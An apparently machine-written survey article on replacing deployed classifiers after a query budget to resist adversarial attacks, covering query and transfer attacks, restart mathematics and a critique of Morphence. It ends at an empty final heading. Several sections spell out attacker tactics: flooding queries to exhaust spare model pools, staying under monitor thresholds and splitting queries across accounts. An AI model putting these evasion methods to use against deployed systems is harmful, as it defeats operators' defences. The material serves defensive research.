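# Replacing classifiers after a set number of queries as a defence against adversarial attacks

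## Attacks on deployed classifiers and the idea of replacing the target

Replacing a classifier after a set number of queries is a defence for machine-learning systems that outsiders can query. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as e-mail into spam and ordinary mail, photographs of road signs into speed limits and stop signs, or software into harmless and malicious. Operators usually train a classifier once, freeze its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and put it into service. Anyone with access can then send it queries, which are inputs for which the model returns an answer, and an attacker can keep sending them until one fools the model. Under the defence, the operator counts the queries and replaces the model with a newly generated one when the count reaches a limit, called the query budget, hoping that what the attacker has learned no longer applies.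 The idea comes from network and software security, where repeatedly changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date is called moving target defence.

### Adversarial examples

A simple spam filter might count *s*, the number of words in a message that are typical of advertising, and *b*, the number typical of business letters. It marks the message as spam when its score, 2*s* − *b*, is greater than 3. On a chart of *s* against *b*, the line 2*s* − *b* = 3 separates spam from ordinary mail and is called the filter's decision boundary. An advertisement with *s* = 4 and *b* = 2 scores 6 and is marked as spam. Adding three business words lowers the score to 3, so the message gets through, although any reader can see that it is still an advertisement. The padded message is an adversarial example, which is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong although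 its true class is unchanged.

The same definition applies to real classifiers, which weigh thousands of quantities and have curved boundaries. For a classifier *f* and an input *x* of true class *y*, *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) defines the altered input *x*′ = *x* + δ as adversarial if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y* while ‖δ‖ < ε, where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the largest change allowed. The kind of change allowed depends on the field. A person should not notice the alteration in a photograph, while altered malware can look completely different as long as it still does its damage. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first adversarial examples against simple spam filters, similar to the toy filter, to 2004, about a decade before researchers found the same weakness in deep neural networks.

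### Query attacks and transfer attacks

An attacker who knows the model's parameters (the white-box case) can calculate which change to the input will move the score fastest. For the toy filter, the attacker only needs to read the two weights. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers and can attack in two ways.

The first is the query attack, which builds an adversarial example step by step from the deployed classifier's answers. In the toy filter example, the attacker adds one business word at a time, and the third altered version passes. Attacks on image classifiers use more sophisticated searches. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, where the model returns a confidence score from which the attacker can estimate the score's slope, from decision-based attacks, where it returns only a label. A common decision-based method starts from an input the model already misclassifies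 and moves along the decision boundary towards the original input. Each step builds on earlier answers, so the search relies on the model staying the same from the first query to the last.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a surrogate model to stand in for the deployed one, builds an adversarial example on it with full knowledge of its parameters, and then sends the example to the real target. Some attackers train the surrogate on public data and send the target nothing until the final attempt. Others train it on the target's answers, which is a form of model extraction. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, describe a black-box attacker who sends the target a batch of harmless and malicious samples, records each answer, and trains several surrogates on the samples and answers. The attacker then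 tries each candidate adversarial example on the surrogates and sends the target only those that fool most of them.

Replacing the classifier after a set number of queries affects these attackers very differently. It can interrupt a query attack partway through. An attacker who extracts a surrogate needs the target's answers only for a while, then does the remaining work offline. An attacker who works from public data makes hardly any queries.

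### The case for replacing the model

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, put the argument in its barest form, with an attack that does not alter any input at all. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction *r* of ordinary inputs wrong. The attacker submits ordinary inputs until one comes back with the wrong answer, which takes 1/*r* tries on average, and from then on submits that one input again and again. Over *m* queries the error rate becomes

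(*m* − 1/*r*) / *m*,

which approaches 1 as *m* grows. Goodfellow's example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 10,000 test images. A classifier that errs on 2 per cent of them gives up its first mistake after about 50 tries, and the attacker can then repeat it 9,950 times, for an error rate of roughly 99.5 per cent. To keep the figure down to 5 per cent over the same 10,000 queries, the classifier would have to be wrong on only about one ordinary input in 10,000. Goodfellow doubts that any fixed classifier can manage this on many tasks, because the inputs themselves are often ambiguous.

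The usual remedies do little here. Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, does not generally reduce errors on ordinary inputs and often adds some. Having a fixed model answer at random according to fixed probabilities is not enough either. The attacker then has to tally how often each input fails, but if the model's most likely answer is wrong for even one input, repeating that input produces errors more than half the time. Goodfellow concluded that the model must keep changing after deployment, and offered this as a direction for research rather than a finished defence.

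A query limit helps only if it is small compared with the number of queries the attacker's search needs. A limit of 10,000 would do almost nothing in the CIFAR-10 example, because the attacker finishes searching after 50.

How freely an attacker can test inputs depends on the setting, and Goodfellow gives two contrasting examples. In the first, someone wears glasses with a misleading pattern to get past a guarded door with face recognition. Each failed attempt risks arrest, so the attacker will make few. But if the same recognition system is on sale, the attacker can buy a copy and test glasses on it in private, and the system at the door will not count those attempts. In the second, attackers try to get a faked image past a detector. They can upload candidates from any number of anonymous accounts, lose nothing when one fails, and need only one to pass. They can then spread that image widely,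 backed by the detector's verdict.

Amich and Eshete applied this argument to adversarial examples. A fixed model that answers every query lets an attacker learn more about it over time, and an attack that succeeds once keeps succeeding. Their scheme, Morphence, is a pool of image classifiers that expires after *Q*<sub>max</sub> queries.

### The doubt: successors inherit mistakes

All of this assumes that the new model makes different mistakes. The toy filter shows how that assumption can fail. Suppose the operator retrains it on fresh mail and the threshold moves from 3 to 2. The padded advertisement, which scored exactly 3, now counts as spam again. But if the sender had added six business words instead of three, the advertisement would have scored 0 and passed both filters. Any filter trained on similar mail is likely to treat business words as a sign of honest mail, so adding them would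 probably still help the sender, even if a particular message that passed the old filter is now caught.

An adversarial example made for one model often works on another, even one with a different architecture and training data. Researchers call this transferability. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces the observation to Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the altered input lines up with the model's weights, much as in the toy filter, but later work found that this explanation does not hold for models trained on ImageNet, a far larger image collection. NIST reports a broader explanation from several studies, which is that different models trained for the same task learn overlapping boundaries.

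Adversarial examples transfer best between similar classifiers, which is a problem for this defence if the replacement resembles the original. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depended heavily on what the two detectors had in common. For one attack the shared network architecture mattered more, and for another the shared pretraining and training data. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between ordinary image models of closely related design, such as a smaller and a larger member of the same family. If an operator generates a successor from the same base model and the same data, attacks on the old classifier are therefore likely to work on the new one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that adversarial examples built on a copy of Google's file-type classifier in Gmail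 still fooled the original, even though the copy was trained from a different random starting point.

Making every model in the series more robust may not solve this. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked purifiers, which are filters that clean an image before the classifier sees it. Adversarial examples built against one purifier succeeded against others 80.4 per cent of the time on average, with no pixel changed by more than 4 steps out of 255. They warn that switching at random among such modules may therefore give no protection. The classifier behind the purifiers stayed the same throughout, so the result applies to an operator who changes the filter and keeps the model, and is weaker evidence about one who replaces both.

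Some evidence suggests that attacks may transfer less reliably to a replacement. Wang and colleagues point out that many transfer experiments allow changes of up to 16 steps out of 255, enough for distortion alone to cause errors, even if the models share no weaknesses. They also found that transfer can be weak between two models of identical architecture when only one has had robustness training. A replacement made differently enough might therefore resist many of the examples that fooled its predecessor. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Katzir and Elovici that it is nearly impossible to predict whether a particular example will transfer to an unseen model. This is a real obstacle for an attacker who has only one attempt, but it matters little if they can try a thousand candidates without penalty.

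Surrogates trained on the target's answers should stay useful even longer after the target is replaced, because most of those answers are correct and any decent replacement must give most of them too. Two filters that each classify 98 per cent of mail correctly must agree on at least 96 per cent of it. Much of what the attacker recorded therefore stays valid, whether or not the finished examples still work.

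### What changes, and what only appears to

Published schemes under the heading of moving target defence do three rather different things, and only one of them is replacement.

Some defences choose among a fixed set of models. *HybridMTD* (2025), by Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, draws four of ten trained networks for each input and takes a majority vote. An input that fools all ten networks will fool any of the 210 possible combinations.

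Other defences replace the models themselves, which is regeneration in the strict sense. A generation is the single model or pool of models in use between one replacement and the next.

A scheme can also change a model's parameters without changing the function they compute. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, examine a defence that periodically rotates the matrices inside a language model in ways that cancel out, so that fragments stolen at different times no longer fit together. *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) uses a similar rearrangement to stop people from combining a model with others without permission. Neither method defends against adversarial examples, because the model's outputs and decision boundary stay the same.

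In *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection*, Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews (2026) review moving target defences with a focus on small networked devices, which an attacker can buy and take apart at leisure. They distinguish "Naive" defences, which cycle among models that never change, from "Full" ones, which generate new models at run time and discard the old. The evidence on real replacement is thin for a literature of this size, as only four of the 122 papers of interest described defences that regenerated and replaced models at run time. These were Morphence; DeepMTD and its successor Sardino, both for road-sign cameras; and MTDroid, for Android malware.

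Ryan and colleagues reject Naive schemes as too weak, arguing that a patient attacker can profile each fixed model in turn. They base this on earlier studies and ran no comparison of their own. One detail in their review supports the argument. In a demanding configuration of StratDef, which selects models according to the expected threat, one model answered more than 98 per cent of queries and one other answered the rest.

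Rashid and Such classify defences by how they respond when the same input is sent twice. A static defence always returns the same answer. A dynamic one may return a different answer at any time. A hybrid one returns the same answer until some condition is met, such as an exhausted query budget, then changes itself and may answer differently. These categories don't match those of Ryan and colleagues, which makes the literature easy to misread. Rashid and Such class StratDef as dynamic and Morphence and DeepMTD as hybrid, while Ryan and colleagues class StratDef as Naive and the other two as Full. To a query attacker, a hybrid defence looks like an ordinary fixed model for the whole of a generation, so the attack's success depends on whether the search finishes before the next change.

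### When to replace

A query count is only one possible trigger.

| Trigger | Example | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | Morphence | Attacks prepared offline use up almost none of the budget |
| Idle time | DeepMTD, for instance while a car is charging | A busy system keeps its old models |
| Every input | Sardino, with new models for each camera frame | No time to check the new models' accuracy |
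| A known leak | A vendor releases a retrained model after the original gets out | The vendor has to learn of the leak |
| Too many failures | MTDroid, which also renews its models after a series of queries | Malware that the detector misses goes uncounted |
| New data | An operator retrains once the old training data have gone out of date | Somebody has to label the new samples correctly |

Counting queries has the advantage that an attacker's probing brings the replacement closer. In Morphence, honest users' queries count as well, so an attacker who sends one query in a hundred gets about a hundredth of the query budget before the pool changes. Ryan and colleagues note, however, that if queries arrive faster than the system can build new models, the operator has to keep the old ones in service, and an attacker could cause this deliberately by flooding the system. They suggest replacing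 models one at a time or generating them much faster. They also question MTDroid's failure count, because a detector has no record of which malware it has missed. When MTDroid renews its models, it mixes incoming samples into the training data, and Ryan and colleagues object that it has no strategy for labelling them.

Whichever trigger an operator picks, the scheme's value depends partly on what the attacker loses when a new generation of the classifier replaces the old one. A half-finished query attack is the most likely to fail, since its next step relies on answers from a model no longer in use. For finished adversarial examples, the survival rate is the share of examples effective against the old generation that still fool the new one. Surrogates and recorded answers may remain useful for several generations. The scheme's value also depends on how much computing time it takes, how much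 accuracy honest users lose, and how risky it is to deploy models that nobody has had time to test.

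## What a reset costs an attacker: memory addresses and a general formula

The extra work a reset creates for an attacker is easiest to count in computer memory, where engineers tried resets before anyone applied them to classifiers. To take over a program, an attacker often needs to know where a particular piece of its code is in memory. Most operating systems therefore use address-space randomisation, which puts the code at a random position each time the program starts. A wrong guess usually crashes the program, so the attacker knows to try another position.

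### Guessing a hidden address

Suppose the code can be at any of *M* positions. If it stays in place, an attacker who never repeats a guess needs (*M* + 1)/2 guesses on average. If the operator redraws the position after every guess, earlier failures no longer rule out any positions, so each guess has a 1/*M* chance of success and the attacker needs *M* guesses on average. Redrawing more often has no further effect, so the operator can at most double the average number of guesses.

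Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, applied this to a web server on 32-bit Linux. The system used 16 random bits to set the memory position they needed to find, which gave 65,536 possibilities. An attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average if the layout is fixed, and 65,536 if it changes after every guess. Their attack on a fixed layout took an average of 216 seconds over ten trials, so at the same speed, changing the layout after every guess would have delayed the attacker by less than four minutes on average.

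Redrawing therefore helps at most as much as one extra random bit. Adding several bits helps far more, since each one doubles the number of positions. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 random bits, enough to rule out guessing over a network. *LIPPEN* (2026), a paper on protecting memory pointers, puts conventional address randomisation at 19 to 28 bits. For a classifier, adding bits corresponds to widening the variety of possible models, which frequent replacement alone does not do.

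### Secrets learned in pieces

Redrawing helps much more when the attacker has to combine several observations. In *Hacking Blind*, Bittau, Belay and colleagues studied servers that restart with the same memory layout after a crash. On 64-bit Linux with 28 random bits, guessing a whole address takes about 134 million tries on average, but an attacker who can test it one byte at a time needs about 640 requests. If the server redraws its layout after each crash, a wrong guess at the second byte also invalidates the first, and the attack fails.

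In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight modelled such attacks with a secret made of four pieces, each with 256 possible values. The attacker searches for one piece at a time and knows when a guess is right. Against a fixed secret, this takes 514 probes on average and never more than 1,024. If the operator redraws the secret every 100 probes, the attacker has to find all four pieces within the same 100 probes. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,095, so the attack takes roughly 110,000 probes. The times below assume 150 probes a second, about the speed of Shacham and colleagues' attack.

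| Operator redraws the secret | Average probes needed | Time at 150 probes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 514 | 3 seconds |
| Every 100 probes | 110,000 | 12 minutes |
| Every 50 probes | 930,000 | 1.7 hours |
| Every 25 probes | 8.5 million | 16 hours |
| Every 4 probes | 17 billion | 3.6 years |

Evans and colleagues regard redrawing every 50 or 100 probes as ineffective, because a persistent attacker soon has a better than 90 per cent chance of success. That is reasonable for a server that answers this fast, although redrawing every 100 probes still multiplies the attacker's work by more than 200. They thought that redrawing every 4 or 25 network messages would add too much overhead, but they report changing one type of key every 100 milliseconds, or about every 15 probes at this speed, with an average slowdown of 14 per cent.

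They expected much less from redrawing against other attacks. It has no effect if the attack never depended on the randomised property. For classifiers, the equivalent attack is an adversarial example that exploits a weakness every generation shares. Redrawing also comes too late if a single leak reveals the whole layout, unless the operator redraws before the attacker can use it. Morpheus, a processor design that *LIPPEN* describes, changes its secret offsets every 50 milliseconds so that leaked information becomes outdated.

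### The reset formula

A query attack on a classifier also builds on earlier answers, but the number of queries it needs varies from one attempt to the next. Let *N* be the number it would need against a classifier that never changed, and *Q* the number the attacker can send to each generation of the classifier before it is replaced. Assume each replacement erases all progress and the next attempt is independent of the last.

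In any one generation the attacker sends min(*N*, *Q*) queries, stopping early if the attack succeeds. With probability P(*N* > *Q*) it does not, and the attacker is back at the start, with the same expected total *C* still to come. Therefore

*C* = E[min(*N*, *Q*)] + P(*N* > *Q*) · *C*,

and solving for *C* gives

*C* = E[min(*N*, *Q*)] / P(*N* ≤ *Q*).

Pal and Reuveni (2016), in *First Passage Under Restart*, derived the same formula for any process that is interrupted and restarted, including chemical reactions and computer searches. For computer searches, they cite earlier work by Luby and colleagues on restarting randomised algorithms. The formula holds for any distribution of *N*, and the distribution determines whether replacement stops the attacker, slows them down, makes no difference or helps them.

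### Four kinds of search

If an attack always needs a fixed number of queries, say 1,000, and the attacker gets 200 per generation, P(*N* ≤ *Q*) is zero and the attack never succeeds. If the attacker gets 1,000 per generation, replacement doesn't delay the attack. The operator therefore has to know how few queries the shortest attack needs, because the limit can't be set from the average.

Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*, looked for this kind of threshold in ordinary software. They measured the shortest time an attacker who knew one memory address would need to collect all the code fragments for an attack. For the programs they tested, including web servers and browsers, the operator would have to re-randomize the memory layout more often than every 1.5 to 3.5 seconds. Intervals of a few milliseconds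 would be safer but would slow the program down. The threshold is harder to set for a classifier, because the number of queries an attack needs varies between inputs and someone may invent a more efficient attack.

**Uniform length.** Suppose the number of queries an attack needs, *N*, is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. Without replacement, the attack takes 500.5 queries on average. If the model is replaced after *Q* = 200 queries, the attacker sends 180.1 queries per generation on average and succeeds in one generation out of five, so the expected total is 180.1/0.2, or about 900. The general formula for the expected total is 1,000 − (*Q* − 1)/2. Even replacing the model after every query raises the total only to 1,000, which is the same factor of two as for the hidden address. The two problems are identical, since a search through 1,000 positions in order is equally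 likely to end at any of them.

In a **memoryless search**, each query has the same chance *p* of success whatever came before. E[min(*N*, *Q*)] then equals P(*N* ≤ *Q*)/*p*, so the expected total is 1/*p* queries for every *Q*, because the attacker has no progress to lose in a reset. Goodfellow's attacker, who submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, searches in this way.

Replacement does limit how much that attacker can exploit a mistake they have found. Goodfellow gives the example of a classifier that errs on 2 per cent of inputs. Replacing the model every 100 queries cuts the error rate under attack from 99.5 per cent to about 58 per cent, and replacing it every 10 queries cuts the rate to about 10 per cent, provided that each new model makes different mistakes.

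Resets can help the attacker when search times are heavy-tailed, meaning that most searches finish quickly but a few take very long, because a reset cuts the long ones short. Suppose three attempts in four take 100 queries and the fourth takes 10,000. The average without resets is 2,575 queries. If the operator replaces the model every 100 queries, the expected total falls to 100/0.75, or about 133.

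### When resets help the attacker

Eliazar and Reuveni (2020), in *Mean-performance of sharp restart I*, give a test for which way resets can work. It compares the mean of *N*, written μ, with its standard deviation σ. If σ is smaller than μ, some values of *Q* slow the search down; if σ is larger, some speed it up. *Mean-performance of Sharp Restart II* (2021) derives the test from the equation

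∫ [*M*(*Q*) − μ] *F*(*Q*) d*Q* = (μ² − σ²)/2,

where *M*(*Q*) is the expected total with a reset every *Q* queries and *F*(*Q*) is the chance that one attempt finishes within *Q*. When the right-hand side is negative, *M*(*Q*) has to fall below μ somewhere. If the mean is infinite, every reset interval helps the searcher.

The test shows only that such values of *Q* exist. For the same search, some values can help the attacker and others can slow them down. In one of Eliazar and Reuveni's examples, the chance that an attempt lasts longer than *t* thousand queries is 1/(1 + *t*²). Without resets, the search takes 1,571 queries on average. Resets every 2,000 queries lower the average to 1,384, resets every 1,000 leave it unchanged, and resets every 500 raise it to 2,318. An operator would therefore have to replace the model more often than every 1,000 queries to slow this attacker down, and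 replacing it less often would help them.

If a search is slow because of its starting point, an attacker who knows this can start again from another point without waiting for the operator to replace the model, so replacement gives them little extra. Replacement helps the attacker more when the search is slow because the model is hard to fool, since models vary and the next one may be easier.

Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, found a similar effect in a model of a computer that rotates among *o* different configurations, such as operating systems. The attacker has a working attack for each with probability *e*. They must also break in again as the computer rotates, and risk detection with probability *p* each time. Their chance of success is

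[1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*o*</sup>] (1 − *p*)<sup>*i*</sup>,

where *i* is the number of break-ins they need, which grows with the number of configurations. For a campaign lasting 24 rotation intervals, with *e* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.02, the chance is about 8 per cent with one configuration, 12 per cent with five and under 1 per cent with twenty. A little variety makes the system less secure, because it is likelier to include something the attacker can break. The later improvement comes entirely from the risk of detection, which many attackers who query a classifier from anonymous accounts don't face.

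Choosing *Q* at random does not avoid these problems. Pal and Reuveni proved that no random schedule of resets gives a searcher a lower average search time than the best fixed interval. They showed that the average under random timing is a weighted mean of the averages under fixed intervals, so random timing also can't be worse for the attacker than the worst fixed interval. The only advantage of random timing for the operator is that the attacker cannot plan around the next replacement.

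### Progress and examples that survive

The formula assumes that a new model makes everything the attacker has learned worthless. If instead a fraction *c* of the progress survives each replacement, an attacker who needs 1,000 queries and can make 200 per generation can build up at most 200/(1 − *c*) queries' worth of progress. If half survives, the attacker never gets beyond 400. At 80 per cent the limit is exactly 1,000, which they approach but never reach. At 90 per cent they succeed in the seventh generation, after about 1,360 queries. A fairly small difference in how much carries over therefore determines whether the attack is impossible or takes about a third longer. In general, the attacker succeeds if *c* is greater than 1 − *Q*/*N*. The value of *c* is probably low for a half-finished query attack and high for recorded answers.

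Finished adversarial examples can also survive a replacement. If the survival rate is *s* each time, an example lasts 1/(1 − *s*) generations of the classifier on average. At 80 per cent that is five, so the attacker needs a new search about once every five generations.

An attacker with a stock of adversarial examples can succeed even if few of them survive. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of surviving, an attacker with 20 examples has a 99 per cent chance that at least one still works, and testing them takes at most 20 queries. Real examples probably don't survive independently, because those that exploit the same weakness tend to fail together. A stock is therefore less dependable unless the attacker built it using several different methods.

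### Shared budgets and several accounts

*Q* is the number of queries from the attacker alone, whereas *Q*<sub>max</sub>, which the operator sets, is the total from all users. If the attacker sends 2 per cent of the traffic and *Q*<sub>max</sub> is 10,000, they get about 200 queries per generation, and an attack that needs 1,000 fails. If they send queries fifty times faster, they make up about half the traffic and get about 5,000, which is more than the attack needs. Honest traffic therefore protects the model only against an attacker who is slow or whom the operator can slow down. Honest queries also count towards *Q*<sub>max</sub> when nobody is attacking, so a service that receives a million of them a day would need 100 new generations daily at this setting.

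If the operator counts only suspicious queries, the attacker can try to stay below the number that triggers a reset. Shacham and colleagues give the example of a monitor that reacts to ten crashes in a minute, which an attacker can evade by causing nine. At that rate, guessing a 16-bit address takes about two and a half days on average, so the monitor only delays the attack. Evans and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker may find probes that never set off the trigger, and suggest combining the trigger with resets at regular intervals.

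Counting queries separately for each account has a similar weakness. If the operator replaces the model when any one account reaches 200 queries, an attacker with ten accounts can send almost 2,000 to the same model. Shacham and colleagues noted in 2004 that attackers already controlled networks of hundreds of thousands of machines, so no single machine needed to connect to the target twice. Only a count across all accounts is reliable against such an attacker, but honest users' queries add to that count too, so it reaches the limit faster than a count for any one account.

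## Morphence: a pool of image classifiers replaced after a fixed number of queries

Morphence counts all users' queries towards a single limit, so an attacker cannot evade the count by opening more accounts. When the total reaches the limit, the operator replaces the whole pool of classifiers at once.

### Building a pool

The operator starts with a base model, an ordinary image classifier with high accuracy, and derives *n* student models from it. Together, the students form one generation.

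The operator first copies the base model *n* times and adds random noise to every weight. Amich and Eshete draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density is

(1/2λ) · exp(−|*z*|/λ),

where *z* is the change to a weight and λ is the average size of the change. With λ = 0.1, the value they chose for images of digits, half the weights move by less than 0.07 and one in twenty moves by more than 0.3. More noise takes the students further from the base model and from each other, but too much ruins them. There is no known way to calculate the largest tolerable λ, so Amich and Eshete raised it step by step until the students could no longer recover.

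The noisy copies classify badly, so the operator retrains them. Retraining them all on the original images would tend to make them resemble the base model again. Each copy is therefore trained on its own version of the training set, with the images shifted or rotated by random amounts. Training stops when accuracy no longer improves. If a copy is still less accurate than the base model by more than a margin the operator has chosen, the operator starts that copy again with less noise.

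Finally, *p* of the *n* students receive adversarial training. Training the base model this way before copying it would take less computation, but every student would then be less accurate on ordinary images. Adversarially training all *n* students has the same drawback. Training only some of them also makes the students less alike. In tests with pools of four, adversarial examples transferred least between students when two of them (for digits) or three (for photographs) had adversarial training, and transferred more when all four had it.

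### The most confident student answers

All *n* students classify each query, and Morphence returns the answer with the highest confidence. Amich and Eshete expected ordinary students to have the highest confidence on ordinary images and adversarially trained ones to have the highest confidence on altered images. They rejected a majority vote because adversarially trained students are less accurate on ordinary images and could outvote the rest. Running every student takes about *n* times as much computing per query as running a single model.

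Choosing by confidence lets an attacker succeed by fooling only one student, as long as that student is more confident than the others. For example, if an altered photograph of a cat leads one ordinary student to answer "dog" with 99 per cent confidence, the pool answers "dog" even if nine adversarially trained students answer "cat" with 80 per cent confidence.

Amich and Eshete also argue that the random noise denies an attacker a model that always answers the same query in the same way. But the operator draws the noise only once per pool, so this is true from one pool to the next but not within a pool.

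Amich and Eshete recognise that an attacker who watches enough of a pool's answers could work out which student responds to which kind of input. One remedy would be to refuse to answer suspicious users, but they thought such users too hard to identify and expected honest users to suffer. They chose to replace the pool instead, though they call this relatively expensive.

### How small the budget can be

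Building a pool takes time, so the operator keeps a buffer of finished spares and builds more in the background. Amich and Eshete give a condition for the buffer never to run out:

*K* · *Q*<sub>max</sub> · *T*<sub>q</sub> > *T*<sub>n</sub>.

*K* is the number of spare pools in the buffer, *Q*<sub>max</sub> is the query budget, *T*<sub>q</sub> is the time the system takes to answer one query and *T*<sub>n</sub> is the time it takes to build a pool of *n* students. The left-hand side is how long the spares last if queries arrive back to back. A smaller budget means pools are replaced more often, so they recommend the smallest budget the condition allows, *T*<sub>n</sub>/(*K* · *T*<sub>q</sub>) rounded up.

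If a pool takes two hours to build, a query takes 10 milliseconds and the buffer holds five spares, the recommended budget is 7,200/(5 × 0.01) = 144,000 queries. At full load the system answers 100 queries a second, so it replaces the pool every 24 minutes.

A single builder cannot keep up this rate, because the system uses five pools every two hours and receives only one. If it starts with a fresh pool in service and five spares, the buffer is empty after 144 minutes. No replacement is ready when the next change is due at 168 minutes, so the pool in service has to stay until the four-hour mark. By then it has answered 576,000 queries, four times its budget. After that, each pool stays in service for two hours.

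The condition therefore guarantees only that the buffer outlasts the first build. To continue indefinitely, one builder has to finish pools at least as fast as the system uses them:

*Q*<sub>max</sub> · *T*<sub>q</sub> ≥ *T*<sub>n</sub>,

which gives a budget of 720,000. *K* has dropped out, because spares can cover a burst of queries but not a lasting shortage. Amich and Eshete do note that *Q*<sub>max</sub> varies with the number of spares, and their formula also gives 720,000 when only one is left. But an operator who sets the budget once, with the buffer full, will choose a figure five times too low. Alternatively, five builders working in parallel could sustain 144,000.

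A budget runs down at the rate queries arrive, regardless of how long each takes to answer, so *T*<sub>q</sub> is also the wrong quantity to use for most services. At one query a second, a single builder can sustain a budget of 7,200 queries. A service that handles 100 queries at a time, each in 10 milliseconds, can answer 10,000 a second and would need a budget of 72 million.

Two hours is an assumed but plausible time for building a pool. The code for Morphence, on GitHub under the name um-dsp, requires a graphics processor and comes with a warning that producing the adversarially trained students could take several hours. The example commands set the pool to be replaced after 1,000 queries. At two hours per pool, one builder can keep up with at most 12,000 queries a day. A service receiving 100 queries a second would need 720 builders.

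Later work also suggests that pools take a lot of computing resources to build. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) built similar pools for models that forecast weather and electricity use, which took 6 to 91 times the resources needed to train the base model. They kept the same pool throughout. An operator who replaced it regularly would have to repeat most of that training for each new pool.

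### Emptying the buffer on purpose

The flood of queries that Ryan and colleagues warned about need not be large. The example service with a budget of 7,200 queries, five spares and one builder normally receives one query a second. If an attacker adds 99 queries a second, each pool expires after 72 seconds, and the last spare goes into service after six minutes.

The builder needs two hours to finish the new pool it started when the first spare left the buffer. The last spare therefore stays in service for nearly two hours and answers about 690,000 queries, almost all from the attacker. If a new pool had always been ready when one was due for replacement, the attacker could have sent at most 7,200 queries to any one pool.

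The operator has no good option at that point. Refusing further queries causes an outage for everyone. Reusing a retired pool lets the attacker exploit whatever they learned about it earlier. Leaving the last pool in place gives the attacker a fixed target and far more queries than the budget allows. Capping total queries per second would protect the buffer, but honest users would have to compete with the attacker for those queries.

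### Results against five attacks

Amich and Eshete tested Morphence on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They built five pools of ten students before testing. Each test used 5,000 images and a budget of 1,000 queries, so each pool classified 1,000 images. For MNIST, they adversarially trained five of the ten students in each pool. For CIFAR-10, they tried both eight and nine.

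They used five attacks:

- **FGSM** changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error, in a single step.
- **C&W**, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake.
- **SPSA** is a query attack that works out from the system's answers how to change the image.
- **Copycat with FGSM** trains a surrogate on the system's answers and runs FGSM on the surrogate.
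- **Copycat with C&W** does the same with C&W.

The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. The CIFAR-10 results for Morphence are for nine adversarially trained students.

| Attack | MNIST: undefended | MNIST: adversarial training | MNIST: Morphence | CIFAR-10: undefended | CIFAR-10: adversarial training | CIFAR-10: Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 83.6 | 75.4 | 82.7 |
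| FGSM | 10.0 | 42.4 | 71.4 | 20.0 | 36.6 | 38.8 |
| C&W | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 40.9 |
| SPSA | 29.0 | 59.4 | 97.8 | 39.0 | 59.1 | 62.8 |
| Copycat with FGSM | 40.3 | 72.8 | 74.1 | 17.0 | 39.3 | 40.8 |
| Copycat with C&W | 97.0 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 55.0 |

Morphence lowers accuracy for honest users by less than one percentage point on MNIST and about one point on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training of a single fixed model lowers it by more than eight. The gains under attack are harder to interpret because Morphence combines a pool of models, adversarial training and replacement.

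The comparison behind Morphence's very large gain against C&W is uneven. Amich and Eshete describe FGSM and C&W as white-box attacks, but the attacker had the parameters of the base model and not those of any student, so these were transfer attacks against Morphence. The near-zero scores of the fixed models suggest that the attacker worked directly on those models.

The undefended MNIST model correctly classified 97.0 per cent of C&W examples built on a surrogate, almost matching Morphence's 97.8 per cent on examples built on the base model. In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, the undefended model scored 51.4 per cent and Morphence 40.9 per cent. C&W makes such small changes that its examples often fail on models other than the one they were built for. Most of Morphence's apparent gain therefore comes from the attacker building examples on a different model from the one under attack.

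Replacement cannot explain the FGSM and C&W results either. All five pools come from the same base model, so replacing a pool does not hinder an attacker who works on that model. A single pool that was never replaced would probably have scored about the same.

In a smaller experiment that helps to isolate the effect of adversarial training, Amich and Eshete built pools of four students without it. Accuracy on MNIST rose from 10 to about 18 per cent against FGSM, and from 0 to about 91 per cent against C&W. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against C&W rose to about 42 per cent. Noise and retraining were therefore enough for most of the gain against C&W, while most of the gain against FGSM on MNIST came from adversarial training. This split is approximate because the main experiment used pools of ten.

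The two Copycat attacks are the closest to what a patient attacker would do, since they need only the system's answers and do the rest offline. Against them, Morphence is at most 1.6 points better than a fixed model with adversarial training. This fits the expectation that attacks built on surrogate models lose little effectiveness when the target changes.

Ryan and colleagues found some of the results hard to interpret and could not tell how often Amich and Eshete had run each of the smaller experiments. Without repeated runs, a difference of one or two points may be chance. Ryan and colleagues also object that the paper does not explain why accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls as more students receive adversarial training. Amich and Eshete do offer a reason, saying that adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

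### Do old examples work on new pools?

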